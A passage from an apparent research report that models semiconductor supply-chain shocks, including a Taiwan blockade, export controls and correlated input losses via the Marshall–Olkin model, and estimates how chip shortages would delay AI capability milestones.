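The count probably misses many small interruptions. TSMC has to tell its shareholders about an earthquake that costs it billions of Taiwan dollars, but a chemical supplier has no reason to announce that it spoiled and replaced one batch. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (Hur and Samtani, 2026) cites a survey in which most companies understood their supply chain risks only as far as their direct suppliers. Some customers may therefore never learn how close they came to a stoppage. The press does cover scares with a striking story, such as a mountain town that supplies the world's quartz, so the top row of the hazard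 table mixes undercounted accidents with well-covered threats.

Another reason no AI chip losses were reported is that the affected inputs had slack. In April 2024, phones and computers used most of TSMC's advanced wafers, and the company had room to make up lost production within the quarter. If an earthquake had removed a fifth of the wafers for three months in 2025, when AI chips used 12% of them, AI chip output would not have fallen, provided that AI chipmakers got the remaining wafers first. In 2027, when AI chips are expected to use 86% of 3-nanometre wafers, the same loss would cut output of the AI chips that depend on that process by 7%, and plants already running above their nominal capacity could not easily make up the loss.

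A modeller who estimated the hazard rate from past losses of AI chips would implicitly assume that future supply chains will have as much slack as past ones. It is safer to count losses of each input, such as a third of the world's helium, and then calculate the damage from the slack expected in the year of the shock.

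## Shared causes and what correlation does

After setting a hazard rate for each input, a modeller has to decide which losses happen together, since a war or a trade dispute can hit several inputs at once. If each input's own risk stays the same, this correlation makes a serious chip shortage less likely when the inputs are ones every AI chip needs, but it makes a total loss more likely when they come from suppliers that can replace one another.

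### Five causes that link inputs

| Cause | Inputs it reaches | Record up to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade of Taiwan | Advanced logic, CoWoS packaging | No blockade so far |
| US–China export controls and retaliation | Gallium, germanium, antimony, graphite, rare earths | Chinese controls in December 2024, April 2025 and October 2025, many now suspended |
| Korean crisis | HBM, ordinary DRAM, Samsung's logic chips | Japanese curbs on chip chemicals in 2019, with no stoppage at leading chipmakers |
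| China–Japan dispute | Yttrium for equipment coatings, Japanese chip chemicals | Chinese restrictions since January 2026 |
| War in the Gulf | Helium, natural gas | Strait of Hormuz closed since February 2026 |

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) recount in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that China has backed its stated policy of "peaceful reunification" with threats and coercion but not full-scale war. A blockade would also hold up some chips made in the United States, because as of August 2025 TSMC still had to send the chips it made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

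The trade conflict between the United States and China has mostly affected materials. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened its reviews of graphite exports. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for American restrictions on chip technology. China's 2025 rare-earth controls began after President Trump announced new tariffs. China's government can restrict so many materials because the country dominates the refining of each. On Akimitsu's concentration index, where a monopoly scores 10,000, graphite processing scores 8,649 and rare-earth processing 8,100.

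China suspended many of these measures after Trump and Xi met in late 2025. The pause on the wider rare-earth controls now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The tariff truce expires on the same day, and the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban ends on 27 January. If the negotiations fail, the United States could lose access to several materials within one month. A model with a constant hazard rate would not reflect this higher risk in January 2027.

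American controls keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had to delay a model because it lacked compute. Much of that loss cancels out in a forecast of when anyone reaches the milestone, because other companies can buy the chips.

A war or political collapse in South Korea would threaten most of the world's HBM supply, since SK Hynix and Samsung have 79% of the market. It would also threaten the ordinary DRAM lines that the two companies could otherwise convert to HBM, as well as Samsung's logic plants, which are one of the few alternatives to TSMC.

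The dispute between China and Japan began in November 2025, when Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that its military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In January China banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods for military purposes in Japan. Hours later it opened an anti-dumping investigation into a chipmaking material, according to Bloomberg Government's *Xi Is Testing Japan's Ties With Trump in Latest Trade Battle* (2026). In February China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and 20 on a watch list, according to *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization' nuclear ambitions* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It announced a listing of the same size in June, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).

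By July, Chinese trade data showed that exports of several critical minerals to Japan had stalled (Japan Today, *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*). Losing yttrium may be the most serious for chipmakers, because their equipment uses it in heat-resistant coatings. Its price outside China has risen 179-fold in two years, and the Financial Times reported in October that Japan could run out within months (summarised in Anews' *China defends rare-earth export curbs on Japan, citing 'remilitarization' concerns* (2026)). Analysts cited by Global Times reply that the shortage is only a forecast, which is true so far.

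China has also raised the cost of importing Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to put thin films on logic and memory chips. Importers must pay deposits of up to 99.2%, AP reported in September. This mainly hurts Japanese exporters and their Chinese customers, and does not stop Japan from supplying plants in Taiwan or South Korea.

The five causes are not independent either. Because the dispute with Japan is about Taiwan, a blockade would probably come with tighter Chinese controls on materials. Under the weakest-link rule, those controls would do little extra damage at first, because losing Taiwan's packaging would already have cut AI chip output to about 11% of normal, but they could still slow the rebuilding of plants elsewhere.

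### Three forms of dependence

The simplest link between two inputs is a single event that disrupts both, as the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted supplies of helium and natural gas. A modeller can represent it with one random draw that removes part of each supply.

Escalation means that one disruption raises the chance of the next. Suppose each shock, including a retaliatory one, triggers 0.3 further shocks on average. Each original shock then leads to 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, shocks in total, counting itself. If the historical rate is 0.40 shocks a year, 0.28 of them are original and 0.12 are retaliation. A modeller who used 0.40 as the rate of original shocks and then simulated retaliation would count retaliation twice and get 0.57 shocks a year.

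China's measures since 2024 look like escalation, but 0.3 is only an illustration. To estimate the real figure, a forecaster would have to count the controls that provoked no retaliation as well as those that did. A shock can also make the next one less likely, as when China's expansion of its rare-earth controls in October 2025 led within weeks to a summit and a truce.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe a more dangerous form of escalation. Because American controls deny China the best chips made in Taiwan, China has less to lose if production there stops. If its leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage in AI, they would also have something to gain from stopping it. That gain would be largest before TSMC's foreign plants could replace those in Taiwan, which gives China a reason to act early. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that politics will matter more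 than chips in any such decision, and that China's leaders may think the talk of AGI is exaggerated. They give a reason to link export controls to the risk of a blockade, but they don't estimate how much the controls raise that risk.

A tense period can also raise all the hazard rates together, even if no single event hits two inputs and no shock causes another. Suppose one year in five is tense, and each of four inputs has a rate of 0.34 in a tense year and 0.04 in a calm one. Each input's rate then averages 0.10. The chance of at least one disruption is 74% in a tense year and 15% in a calm one, which averages 27%. If each rate were always 0.10 and the inputs were independent, the chance would be 33%.

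Tension and escalation spread shocks over months or years, whereas a single event causes losses that begin at the same time. The timing affects AI chip output because losses of different inputs overlap when they happen at once but add up when they happen one after another.

### The Marshall–Olkin model

The standard model of shared shocks comes from *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution* (Marshall and Olkin, 1966), a report for Boeing's research laboratories. One of its examples is a jet engine that explodes and destroys the engine next to it. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) still calls the model canonical.

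For two inputs, say memory and packaging, the model has three independent streams of events. Events that hit only memory occur at a rate λ₁, events that hit only packaging at λ₂, and events that hit both at λ₁₂. Memory's total hazard rate is the sum of the streams that reach it, λ₁ + λ₁₂, and packaging's is λ₂ + λ₁₂. The rate at which anything goes wrong is λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂, with the shared events counted once. The chance that memory is still undisturbed after *s* years and packaging after *t* years is

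exp(−λ₁*s* − λ₂*t* − λ₁₂ max(*s*, *t*))

because no memory-only event may occur before *s*, no packaging-only event before *t*, and no shared event before the later of the two.

The times until each input's first disruption have a correlation of λ₁₂/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂). Random Services' *Marshall-Olkin Distributions* notes that this is also the probability that both inputs fail at the same moment.

If four inputs are each disrupted independently at a rate of 0.10 a year, the total rate is 0.40, and the chance of at least one disruption in a year is 1 − e^(−0.40), or 33%. If half of each input's rate instead comes from events that hit all four at once, each input has its own events at a rate of 0.05, and the shared events also occur at a rate of 0.05. The total rate is then 4 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the chance of at least one disruption in a year falls to 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%, even though each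 input is disrupted as often as before.

| Share of each input's rate that comes from the common event | Chance of any disruption in a year | Chance that all four are disrupted in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.01% |
| A quarter | 28% | 2.5% |
| Half | 22% | 4.9% |
| All | 9.5% | 9.5% |

A real crisis might reach only some of the inputs. Marshall and Olkin showed that the model keeps the same form when a shared shock can disable both components, one of them or neither. Suppose a crisis occurs at a rate of 0.10 a year and hits each of the four inputs with a 50% chance, independently of the others. It still adds 0.05 to each input's rate, but the chance of any disruption is now 25% rather than 22%. Only one crisis in 16 reaches all four inputs. Engineers who assess industrial plant safety call this the binomial failure rate model.

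The original model describes components that fail permanently, whereas chip supplies recover. A modeller can let the streams keep running after each recovery, so that the same input can fail again. The rates also stay constant whatever has already happened, so the model cannot represent escalation or tense periods, which require rates that change during the simulation.

### Inputs that AI chips all need

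In reliability theory, a series system works only if every component works. AI chip production is a series system under the weakest-link rule, so a large loss in any one period is less likely if disruptions to its inputs tend to occur together than if they are independent.

To prove this, let *S*ᵢ equal 1 if input *i* avoids a shock during the period and 0 if it does not, and let *p*ᵢ be the chance of a shock. If every shock would cut AI chip output by 30%, output escapes a 30% loss only if all the *S*ᵢ equal 1. For two inputs the chance of that is

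E[*S*₁*S*₂] = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) + Cov(*S*₁, *S*₂)

where E denotes an average and Cov the covariance, which is positive when the inputs tend to fail or survive together. Without the covariance, the right-hand side is the answer for independent inputs. A positive covariance therefore raises the chance of escaping the loss.

With more inputs, the proof needs a condition called association. It requires a covariance of at least zero between any two quantities that can only rise when more inputs survive. The product *S*₁*S*₂…*S*ₙ₋₁ is such a quantity, and so is *S*ₙ. This gives

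E[*S*₁*S*₂…*S*ₙ] ≥ E[*S*₁*S*₂…*S*ₙ₋₁] × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Repeating the step for each remaining input leads to

E[*S*₁*S*₂…*S*ₙ] ≥ (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The right-hand side is the chance that *n* independent inputs all survive, so associated inputs are at least as likely to avoid the loss. Huseby and Dahl prove the general result for component lifetimes in *STK3405*, a University of Oslo lecture course.

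The conclusion also holds when shocks differ in size. For any loss *x*, let *S*ᵢ equal 1 if the shock to input *i* would by itself cut AI chip output by less than *x*. The same steps then show that dependence either lowers the probability of losing *x* or more or leaves it unchanged. Since this is true for every *x*, dependence cannot raise the average loss either.

Suppose four inputs each have a 10% chance of losing 30% of their supply, and there is no slack. The chance of a 30% loss of output is 34% if the supply losses are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. Perfect correlation cuts the average loss of output from 10.3% to 3%, because four simultaneous supply losses of 30% reduce output by only 30%.

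Association is a stronger condition than positive correlation between every pair. Suppose three inputs each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, all three fail together in 1.1% of years, and only one fails in any other bad year. Each pair fails together slightly more often than the 1% expected under independence, yet the chance of at least one failure is 27.8%, compared with 27.1% for independent inputs. Failures in the Marshall–Olkin model are always associated, so correlation cannot raise the chance of at least one failure in that model.

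A more practical limit is that the result assumes each input's risk stays fixed. A modeller who adds a war to a list of shocks without lowering their rates makes every input riskier and the forecast worse. War could also raise each input's risk by lengthening disruptions, for example if many damaged plants needed the same equipment at once.

The result also depends on the weakest-link rule. If losses compounded, as they do when separate faults ruin the same chips, four simultaneous losses of 30% would leave 0.7⁴, or 24%, of output. Perfect correlation would still reduce the average loss, from 11.5% to 7.6%, but it would raise the chance of a 76% loss from 0.01% to 10%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.1, the simultaneous losses would be only a little worse than the largest one alone, so the weakest-link result is a good approximation when inputs are in short supply.

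Finally, the proof covers one period, so it does not limit the total damage when escalation spreads losses over several.

### Suppliers that can replace each other

A parallel system, such as an aircraft that can fly on either of two engines, fails only when all its components fail. Marshall and Olkin observed that positive dependence between two components makes it more likely that both survive and more likely that both fail. Positive dependence therefore makes a series system more reliable but a parallel system less reliable.

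Suppose two suppliers each make half of an input, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time and exactly one fails 18% of the time. If their failures are perfectly correlated, both fail 10% of the time and one never fails alone. The average loss is 10% of the input in both cases, but perfect correlation makes a total loss ten times as likely.

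Correlation between suppliers matters more when AI chips need only part of an input's supply and AI chipmakers get priority in a shortage. Suppose two suppliers each provide half of the input and each have a 10% chance of failing, and AI chips use half of the total. Losing one supplier does not reduce AI chip output, but losing both stops it. The average loss of AI chips is therefore 1% if the suppliers fail independently and 10% if they always fail together.

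HBM has much less slack. This example uses 2025 market shares and assumes that AI chips use 90% of supply and that SK Hynix and Samsung each have a 5% yearly chance of stopping production for the year. AI chip output falls to 87% of normal if only Samsung stops, 48% if only SK Hynix stops, and 23% if both stop. Both companies would stop in the same year once in 400 years if the stoppages were independent, but once in 20 years if every stoppage came from a Korean crisis that hit both. That shared cause raises the average yearly loss of output from 3.3% to 3.8%.

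AI chip production needs all of its inputs, so they are in series, but the suppliers of each input can partly replace one another, so they are partly in parallel. Correlation between memory and packaging disruptions makes a large loss less likely, while correlation between disruptions at two memory makers makes it more likely, so a modeller can't describe dependence with a single correlation.

### Counting Taiwan once

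Losing Taiwan would cut the supply of both logic and packaging, so a portfolio model should represent it as one event with its own size and duration. If a modeller gave each input an independent chance of losing Taiwan, the simulation would lose the island about twice as often, and each loss would typically destroy only its wafer plants or only its packaging lines.

The separate hazard rates may already include the war. Suppose experts say that logic and packaging are each disrupted at a rate of 0.10 a year from all causes, and the modeller wants to add the loss of Taiwan as a separate event at a rate of 0.03. Each input's rate is the sum of the rates of the events that affect it, so the modeller has to lower the rate from other causes to 0.07 for each input. The total is then 0.07 + 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.17, which gives a 16% chance of any disruption in a year. Adding the war without lowering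 the other rates gives a total of 0.23 and a 21% chance.

The subtraction is right only if the original rates include a war. Experts who estimate the risk to logic supply probably have Taiwan in mind. A rate based on disruptions in the past 34 months does not include a war over Taiwan, because none took place, so the modeller should add that risk without subtracting anything. A rate also leaves out the loss of Taiwan if it counts only shocks that remove "between 30% and 50%" of supply, rather than "at least 30%".

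A model that lets trade conflicts escalate into a blockade can count the same blockade risk twice. A published probability of a blockade covers every route to one, including escalation from a trade conflict. If the forecast implies 0.03 blockades a year and simulated trade conflicts already produce 0.01, a separate random draw should add only the remaining 0.02.

Taiwan's earthquakes should be modeled the same way on a smaller scale, since one earthquake can stop TSMC's wafer plants and packaging lines on the same day.

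### How well anyone can estimate the correlations

With four inputs, a full Marshall–Olkin model has 15 rates, one for each combination of inputs that an event could hit. Karlis (2003), in *ML Estimation for Multivariate Shock Models via an EM Algorithm*, wrote that researchers had rarely applied multivariate models of this kind, mainly because they were hard to fit to data. Better algorithms help with the computation, but the main difficulty here is the shortage of events. Even if half of each input's risk came from one shared event, that event would happen only once in 20 years on average. There is an 87% chance that a 34-month record would not include it, and a forecaster would need 60 years of data for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

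Knowing how often each pair of inputs fails together is not enough to determine the overall risk of disruption. Suppose four inputs each fail at a rate of 0.10 per year, and each pair fails together at a rate of 0.02 per year. If every shared event hits all four inputs, the chance of at least one disruption in a year is 29%. If each hits only two, the chance is 24%, and no single event disrupts all four.

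Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, used a language model to extract risks and opportunities from the public documents of Intel, Infineon, Texas Instruments, Air Liquide and the wafer maker Siltronic. Trade restrictions were the dominant risk across the five companies. The scoring favored this result by giving extra weight to categories whose effects tend to spread, including geopolitical ones. The rankings agreed only moderately with those of industry experts, with a correlation of 0.55 for risks. The companies' shared concern about trade restrictions is a reason to include them as a common cause in a model, but it does not show how often they would stop two inputs at once.

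A modeller can still test how much the uncertainty matters by running the model with several correlation values. In the four-input example, going from no shared risk to fully shared risk cuts the chance of any disruption by a factor of about 3.5 and multiplies the chance of losing all four inputs by more than a thousand. Under the weakest-link rule, with losses of similar size, only the first change affects AI chip output. The correlation between suppliers of the same input deserves more attention. Even without a record of past failures, an analyst can check for some of its causes, such as whether two memory makers operate in the same country, buy gas from the same source or depend on the same export licence.

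## From lost chips to delayed milestones

A modeller who knows how many chips a shock removes still has to convert that loss into a delay. The length of the delay depends on how much of AI progress comes from new chips and on whether chip output later returns to the level it would have reached without the shock.

### Why time horizons follow compute

Whitfill and colleagues use two equations to link compute to the time horizon, METR's measure of task length:

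*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling *A* has the same effect as doubling *C*. *F* can be any smooth function. In the second equation, *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

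Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. While *E*^λ grows faster than *A*^β, this rate rises, which speeds up the growth of *A*^β. The rate settles when both grow equally fast, and *A* then grows λ/β times as fast as *E*.

If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate *g*, the product *AC* grows at (1 + λ/β)*g*. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when *AC* rises by 1%. Then

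growth rate of the time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β)*g*

As long as γ is constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant from 2019 to 2025, because time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates.

The second equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial, so the model excludes a software-only singularity. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers and assume OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers would offset less of the slowdown than human ones, because they run on the same scarce chips.

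### What the Llama and Qwen test supports

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should give a straight line for models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly released models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

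A single slope relating time horizon to training compute explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing for different starting levels. Correcting for the large Llama models having too little training data for their size raised this to 95%. The slope was about 0.45 on logarithmic scales, so ten times the training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The line bends slightly at the top, which would mean extra compute brings diminishing returns. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the bend, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon under OpenAI's compute projection grew from two years to seven. They don't treat the test as decisive because it covers only two families.

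The test also checks only the first equation. Each family holds its algorithms fixed, so the data can't show whether a chip shortage would slow the discovery of better ones. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounted for a little over half of the combined growth. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, halving compute growth would cut time horizon growth by about 27%. The rest of the 50% cut depends on the second equation, an assumption about how research works. The split is rough because the 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from twofold to 37-fold a year.

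### Delays that last

In OpenAI's projection, compute growth slows and stays slow, so later milestones are delayed more. A month-long time horizon is therefore delayed by four years at 50% reliability but by seven years at 80%, which takes longer to reach. A supply shock ends, so the delay it causes can stop growing from one milestone to the next.

Suppose compute growth runs a fraction *L* below trend for *D* years. In that time, compute makes only (1 − *L*) × *D* years' worth of its normal progress. If it then resumes its old growth rate from the lower level, it never makes up the difference, and under the proportional rule every later milestone arrives late by

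delay = *L* × *D*

A 30% cut in growth for half a year delays a milestone by 0.15 years, or about eight weeks. If algorithms kept improving regardless of compute, the delay would be about a month.

A milestone that arrives just after the shock slips by less than *L* × *D*, because algorithms take months to respond to a change in compute. A distant milestone can slip by more if compute growth has slowed by then. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecasting model by Thomas Kwa, assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that annual growth then falls from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058.

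On that path, a shock that removes 0.15 years (about eight weeks) of growth before 2029 leaves compute 13% below its planned level. Closing that gap takes about two and a half months if compute doubles every year, and almost eight months if it grows by a quarter. The delay lengthens in this way only if growth slows at a fixed date, for example because investment reaches its limit. If growth instead slows when compute reaches a fixed level, the shock postpones the slowdown too, and the delay stays at eight weeks.

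### Delays that fade

The delay shrinks if chip output returns to its old path instead of growing from a lower level. If the same stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 triples every year, it would grow by 14.6 million to 34.6 million in six months without a shock. A shock that removes 30% of those new chips leaves the stock 4.4 million short, about a month and a half behind schedule.

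If factories then deliver as many chips as originally planned, the shortfall stays at 4.4 million while the stock keeps growing. A year after the shock ends, the stock is 99.5 million instead of the planned 103.9 million, so it is two weeks behind schedule. After another year it is five days behind.

The assumed tripling may be too fast. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for new capacity, the delay would still be about 18 days after a year, because the missing chips matter for longer when growth is slower.

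These are delays in the chip stock, but the milestone also depends on the experiments those chips would have run. If λ and β are both set to 1 for convenience, the time horizon is about four weeks behind schedule when the shock ends and two and a half weeks behind a year later. The delay at the end of the shock is shorter than the chip stock's because losing chips slows research only gradually. A year later it is longer than the stock's because research also takes time to recover.

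The table compares the two kinds of recovery for a stock that triples yearly, ignoring the slower response of algorithms.

| Shock | Recovery of chip output | Delay when the shock ends | Delay a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of new chips lost for six months | Returns to its old path | 1.5 months | 2 weeks |
| Growth of the stock 30% below trend for six months | Old growth rate from a lower level | 1.8 months | 1.8 months |
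| All new chips lost for a year | Returns to its old path | 12 months | 2.7 months |
| All new chips lost for a year | Old growth rate from a lower level | 12 months | 12 months |

The 1.5-month and 1.8-month figures differ because they are based on slightly different losses. In the first row, the shock removes 30% of the chips in the original plan. In the second row, each month's deliveries are also smaller because the stock they build on is below plan.

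### Missing deliveries and unbuilt factories

A shock comes close to the fading case when it interrupts production without damaging factories or delaying the construction of new ones. A six-month helium shortage might leave plants partly idle, but they could run normally afterwards, and plants due to open the next year could still open on time. A closed port could do even less lasting harm, because finished chips would sit in a warehouse and reach data centres when the port reopened.

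Lasting delays come from destroyed or unbuilt capacity. In the third row of the table, full recovery from a year's stoppage requires factories to restart at three times their earlier output, which could happen only if builders had kept expanding them during the stoppage. That is hardly plausible after an invasion of Taiwan, and even the last row would be optimistic if factories remained in ruins for years after the fighting ended.

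A halt in ASML's deliveries would hold back new plants rather than existing ones, so the delay would appear later and last until ASML had caught up on its orders.

A temporary chip shortage can cause a lasting loss, even if no factory is damaged, when it leads investors to delay spending. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, developers facing uncertain returns tend to invest in steps, deploying a product and seeing what it earns before committing to the next expansion. A shortage that cut this year's revenue could therefore postpone next year's order. Larger projects also take longer from start to deployment, so a missed start takes longer to make up as the industry grows. High chip prices after a shock would have the opposite effect by rewarding anyone who could build faster, in which case *L* × *D* would overestimate the delay.

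Leading developers have some protection because their compute grows faster than the world's. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027. It attributed 2.25-fold growth to world supply and 1.5-fold to the company's rising share, so world supply accounts for two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If the company's share kept rising as planned, a shock that slowed the world's growth by 30% for half a year would set the company back about five weeks instead of eight. Epoch AI thinks this protection could weaken within a few years.

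### How AI research feeds back into the delay

In the AI Futures Project's model, effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and it determines how capable the AI systems are. More capable systems take over more of the coding and become better at choosing experiments, a skill called research taste. Coding labour, experimental compute and research taste determine how fast software efficiency improves, and higher efficiency raises effective compute again.

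The forecasters' previous model treated labour as the only input to software progress. Adding experimental compute as an input pushed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder back by about a year, and projecting slower growth in compute and staff pushed it back by about another year. These two changes were part of a five-year shift in the forecast, from January 2027 to December 2031, in the versions with median parameters.

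Feedback between AI capability and AI research can magnify a chip shortage by prolonging its effects. Less research during the shortage makes the next AI systems less capable, and those systems then contribute less to later research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the strength of this feedback. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

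Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point. They spread a fourfold speed-up, self-reported by Anthropic's engineers, over the 16 points gained since early 2025. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

The stronger the feedback loop between AI and research, the longer lost research matters after chip supply has returned to its old path. Suppose software efficiency triples every year and β is 1. With no feedback from AI to research, half of the gap in software efficiency closes in about eight months. With feedback of 9% per point, closing half the gap takes about a year and a half, and at 15% the gap never closes. A shock whose effects would fade in a weak loop can therefore cause a lasting delay if it comes when AI already does much of the research.

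New chips matter less if progress has begun to accelerate on its own. In 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, once AI has fully automated AI research, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. A few months without deliveries would delay progress only slightly in these simulations, because it could continue on existing chips. In the median simulation, however, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only taste improves, so the fifth takes about twice as long as the first. Keeping the same pace then requires more compute, and a chip shortage would come when experiments already limit progress.

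Which shocks a forecast has to include also depends on the milestone. A forecast of when AI can take over coding only has to include shocks before that date, while a forecast of superintelligence also has to include shocks during the years when AI is automating research.

These results come mostly from the structure of the models. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameter values have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kwa's model reduces the project's 33 parameters to eight and still gives a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development, so the date doesn't depend on every detail. Kwa also found that changing the relative importance of labour and compute barely moved the date, because both grow quickly in the model. In a supply shock, compute would no longer grow quickly, so this finding doesn't show that chips are unimportant.

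### How far compute limits research

The two main estimates of whether more labour can replace missing compute both come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), and they contradict each other. The baseline model implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes, so more AI researchers could make up for a chip shortage. The alternative accounts for useful experiments getting bigger as the leading AI models do, and gives an elasticity of substitution close to zero, which means the added researchers would have to wait for experiments to run.

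The forecasting models use values between these extremes. According to METR, the AI Futures Project's median estimate corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.87, so labour can replace a good deal of missing compute, though less easily as more goes missing. Kwa sets the elasticity at exactly 1 and gives compute 65% to 88% of the combined weight in research. He describes his parameter values as educated guesses.

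Spending data show how much research depends on chips, but not how well it would adapt to a shortage. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of research compute running its internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. AI labour and experiments therefore compete for the same chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experimental bottlenecks, but a chip shortage would still slow research in its model because the supply of AI research labour depends on physical compute.

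There is also some evidence that new algorithms help little without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues report findings that algorithmic efficiency in the first stage of training has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If many improvements work only with more compute, developers who stopped getting chips would eventually gain little from better algorithms. But researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. In a long shortage, they could look for methods that suit the chips they have.

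A developer that lost chips might also protect its experiments from part of the shortage by rationing service to customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens, the units of text that language models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. But by rationing service, the developer would lose some of the revenue that pays for the next generation of chips.

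In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A modeller should therefore vary how much AI progress depends on compute from run to run. Experiments that give research teams random amounts of labour and compute could provide better evidence, but they would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest surveying managers instead, which would be cheaper, about how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. For supply shocks, it would be worth asking about half the compute too, because losing chips may slow progress more than gaining them speeds it up.

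## The two models compared in one calculation

The two models can be compared by hand if every shock of a given kind causes the same delay. The calculation below uses a milestone that would arrive in five years without any shocks. Its rates and delays are illustrative.

- **Taiwan case.** The world loses Taiwan's chip production at a rate of 0.03 times a year, and each loss delays the milestone by three years. This is the single-event model.
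- **Independent case.** Unrelated partial shocks arrive at a rate of 0.6 a year. Each causes a delay of 0.15 years, or about eight weeks, the result of cutting compute growth by 30% for half a year.
- **Successive case.** Crises arrive at a rate of 0.12 a year. Each brings five of the same partial shocks one after another, for a total delay of 0.75 years.
- **Simultaneous case.** The same crises arrive, but all five shocks hit different inputs at once. Under the weakest-link rule only one of them counts, so each crisis costs 0.15 years.

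The rate for Taiwan is close to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's assumption of a 40% chance of severe war by 2042, or about 2.6% a year. Three years is between the published estimates of 20 months and 15 years. The rate for partial shocks is between the observed rates for severe losses of an input and for interruptions of any size.

### The working

The calculation assumes that events follow a Poisson process, in which they occur independently at a constant rate. If *m* is the expected number of events, the chance of exactly *k* is

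e^(−*m*) × *m*ᵏ / *k*!

In the Taiwan case, *m* is 5 × 0.03 = 0.15, and the mean delay is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 years. The chance of at least one loss is 1 − e^(−0.15), or 13.9%. A single loss causes a delay of more than two years, so the probability is 13.9% for both thresholds in the table below.

In the independent case, *m* is 3, and the mean delay is again 0.45 years. The median is also 0.45 years, or three shocks, because the chance of two or fewer shocks is 42% and the chance of three or fewer is 65%. Six shocks add up to 0.9 years, so a delay of more than one year requires at least seven, which has a probability of 3.4%. A delay of more than two years requires at least 14 shocks, which has a probability of about three in a million.

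In the successive case, *m* is 0.6. About 55% of runs have no crisis, so the median delay is zero. Two crises cause a delay of 1.5 years and three cause 2.25, so the chance of a delay longer than one year is 1 − e^(−0.6) × (1 + 0.6) = 12.2%, and the chance of a delay longer than two years is 2.3%. The simultaneous case has the same number of crises, but its mean delay is only 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 years.

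| Case | Expected events in five years | Delay per event | Mean delay | Median delay | Chance of over 1 year | Chance of over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.15 | 3 years | 0.45 years | 0 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Independent | 3 | 0.15 years | 0.45 years | 0.45 years | 3.4% | Near zero |
| Successive | 0.6 | 0.75 years | 0.45 years | 0 | 12.2% | 2.3% |
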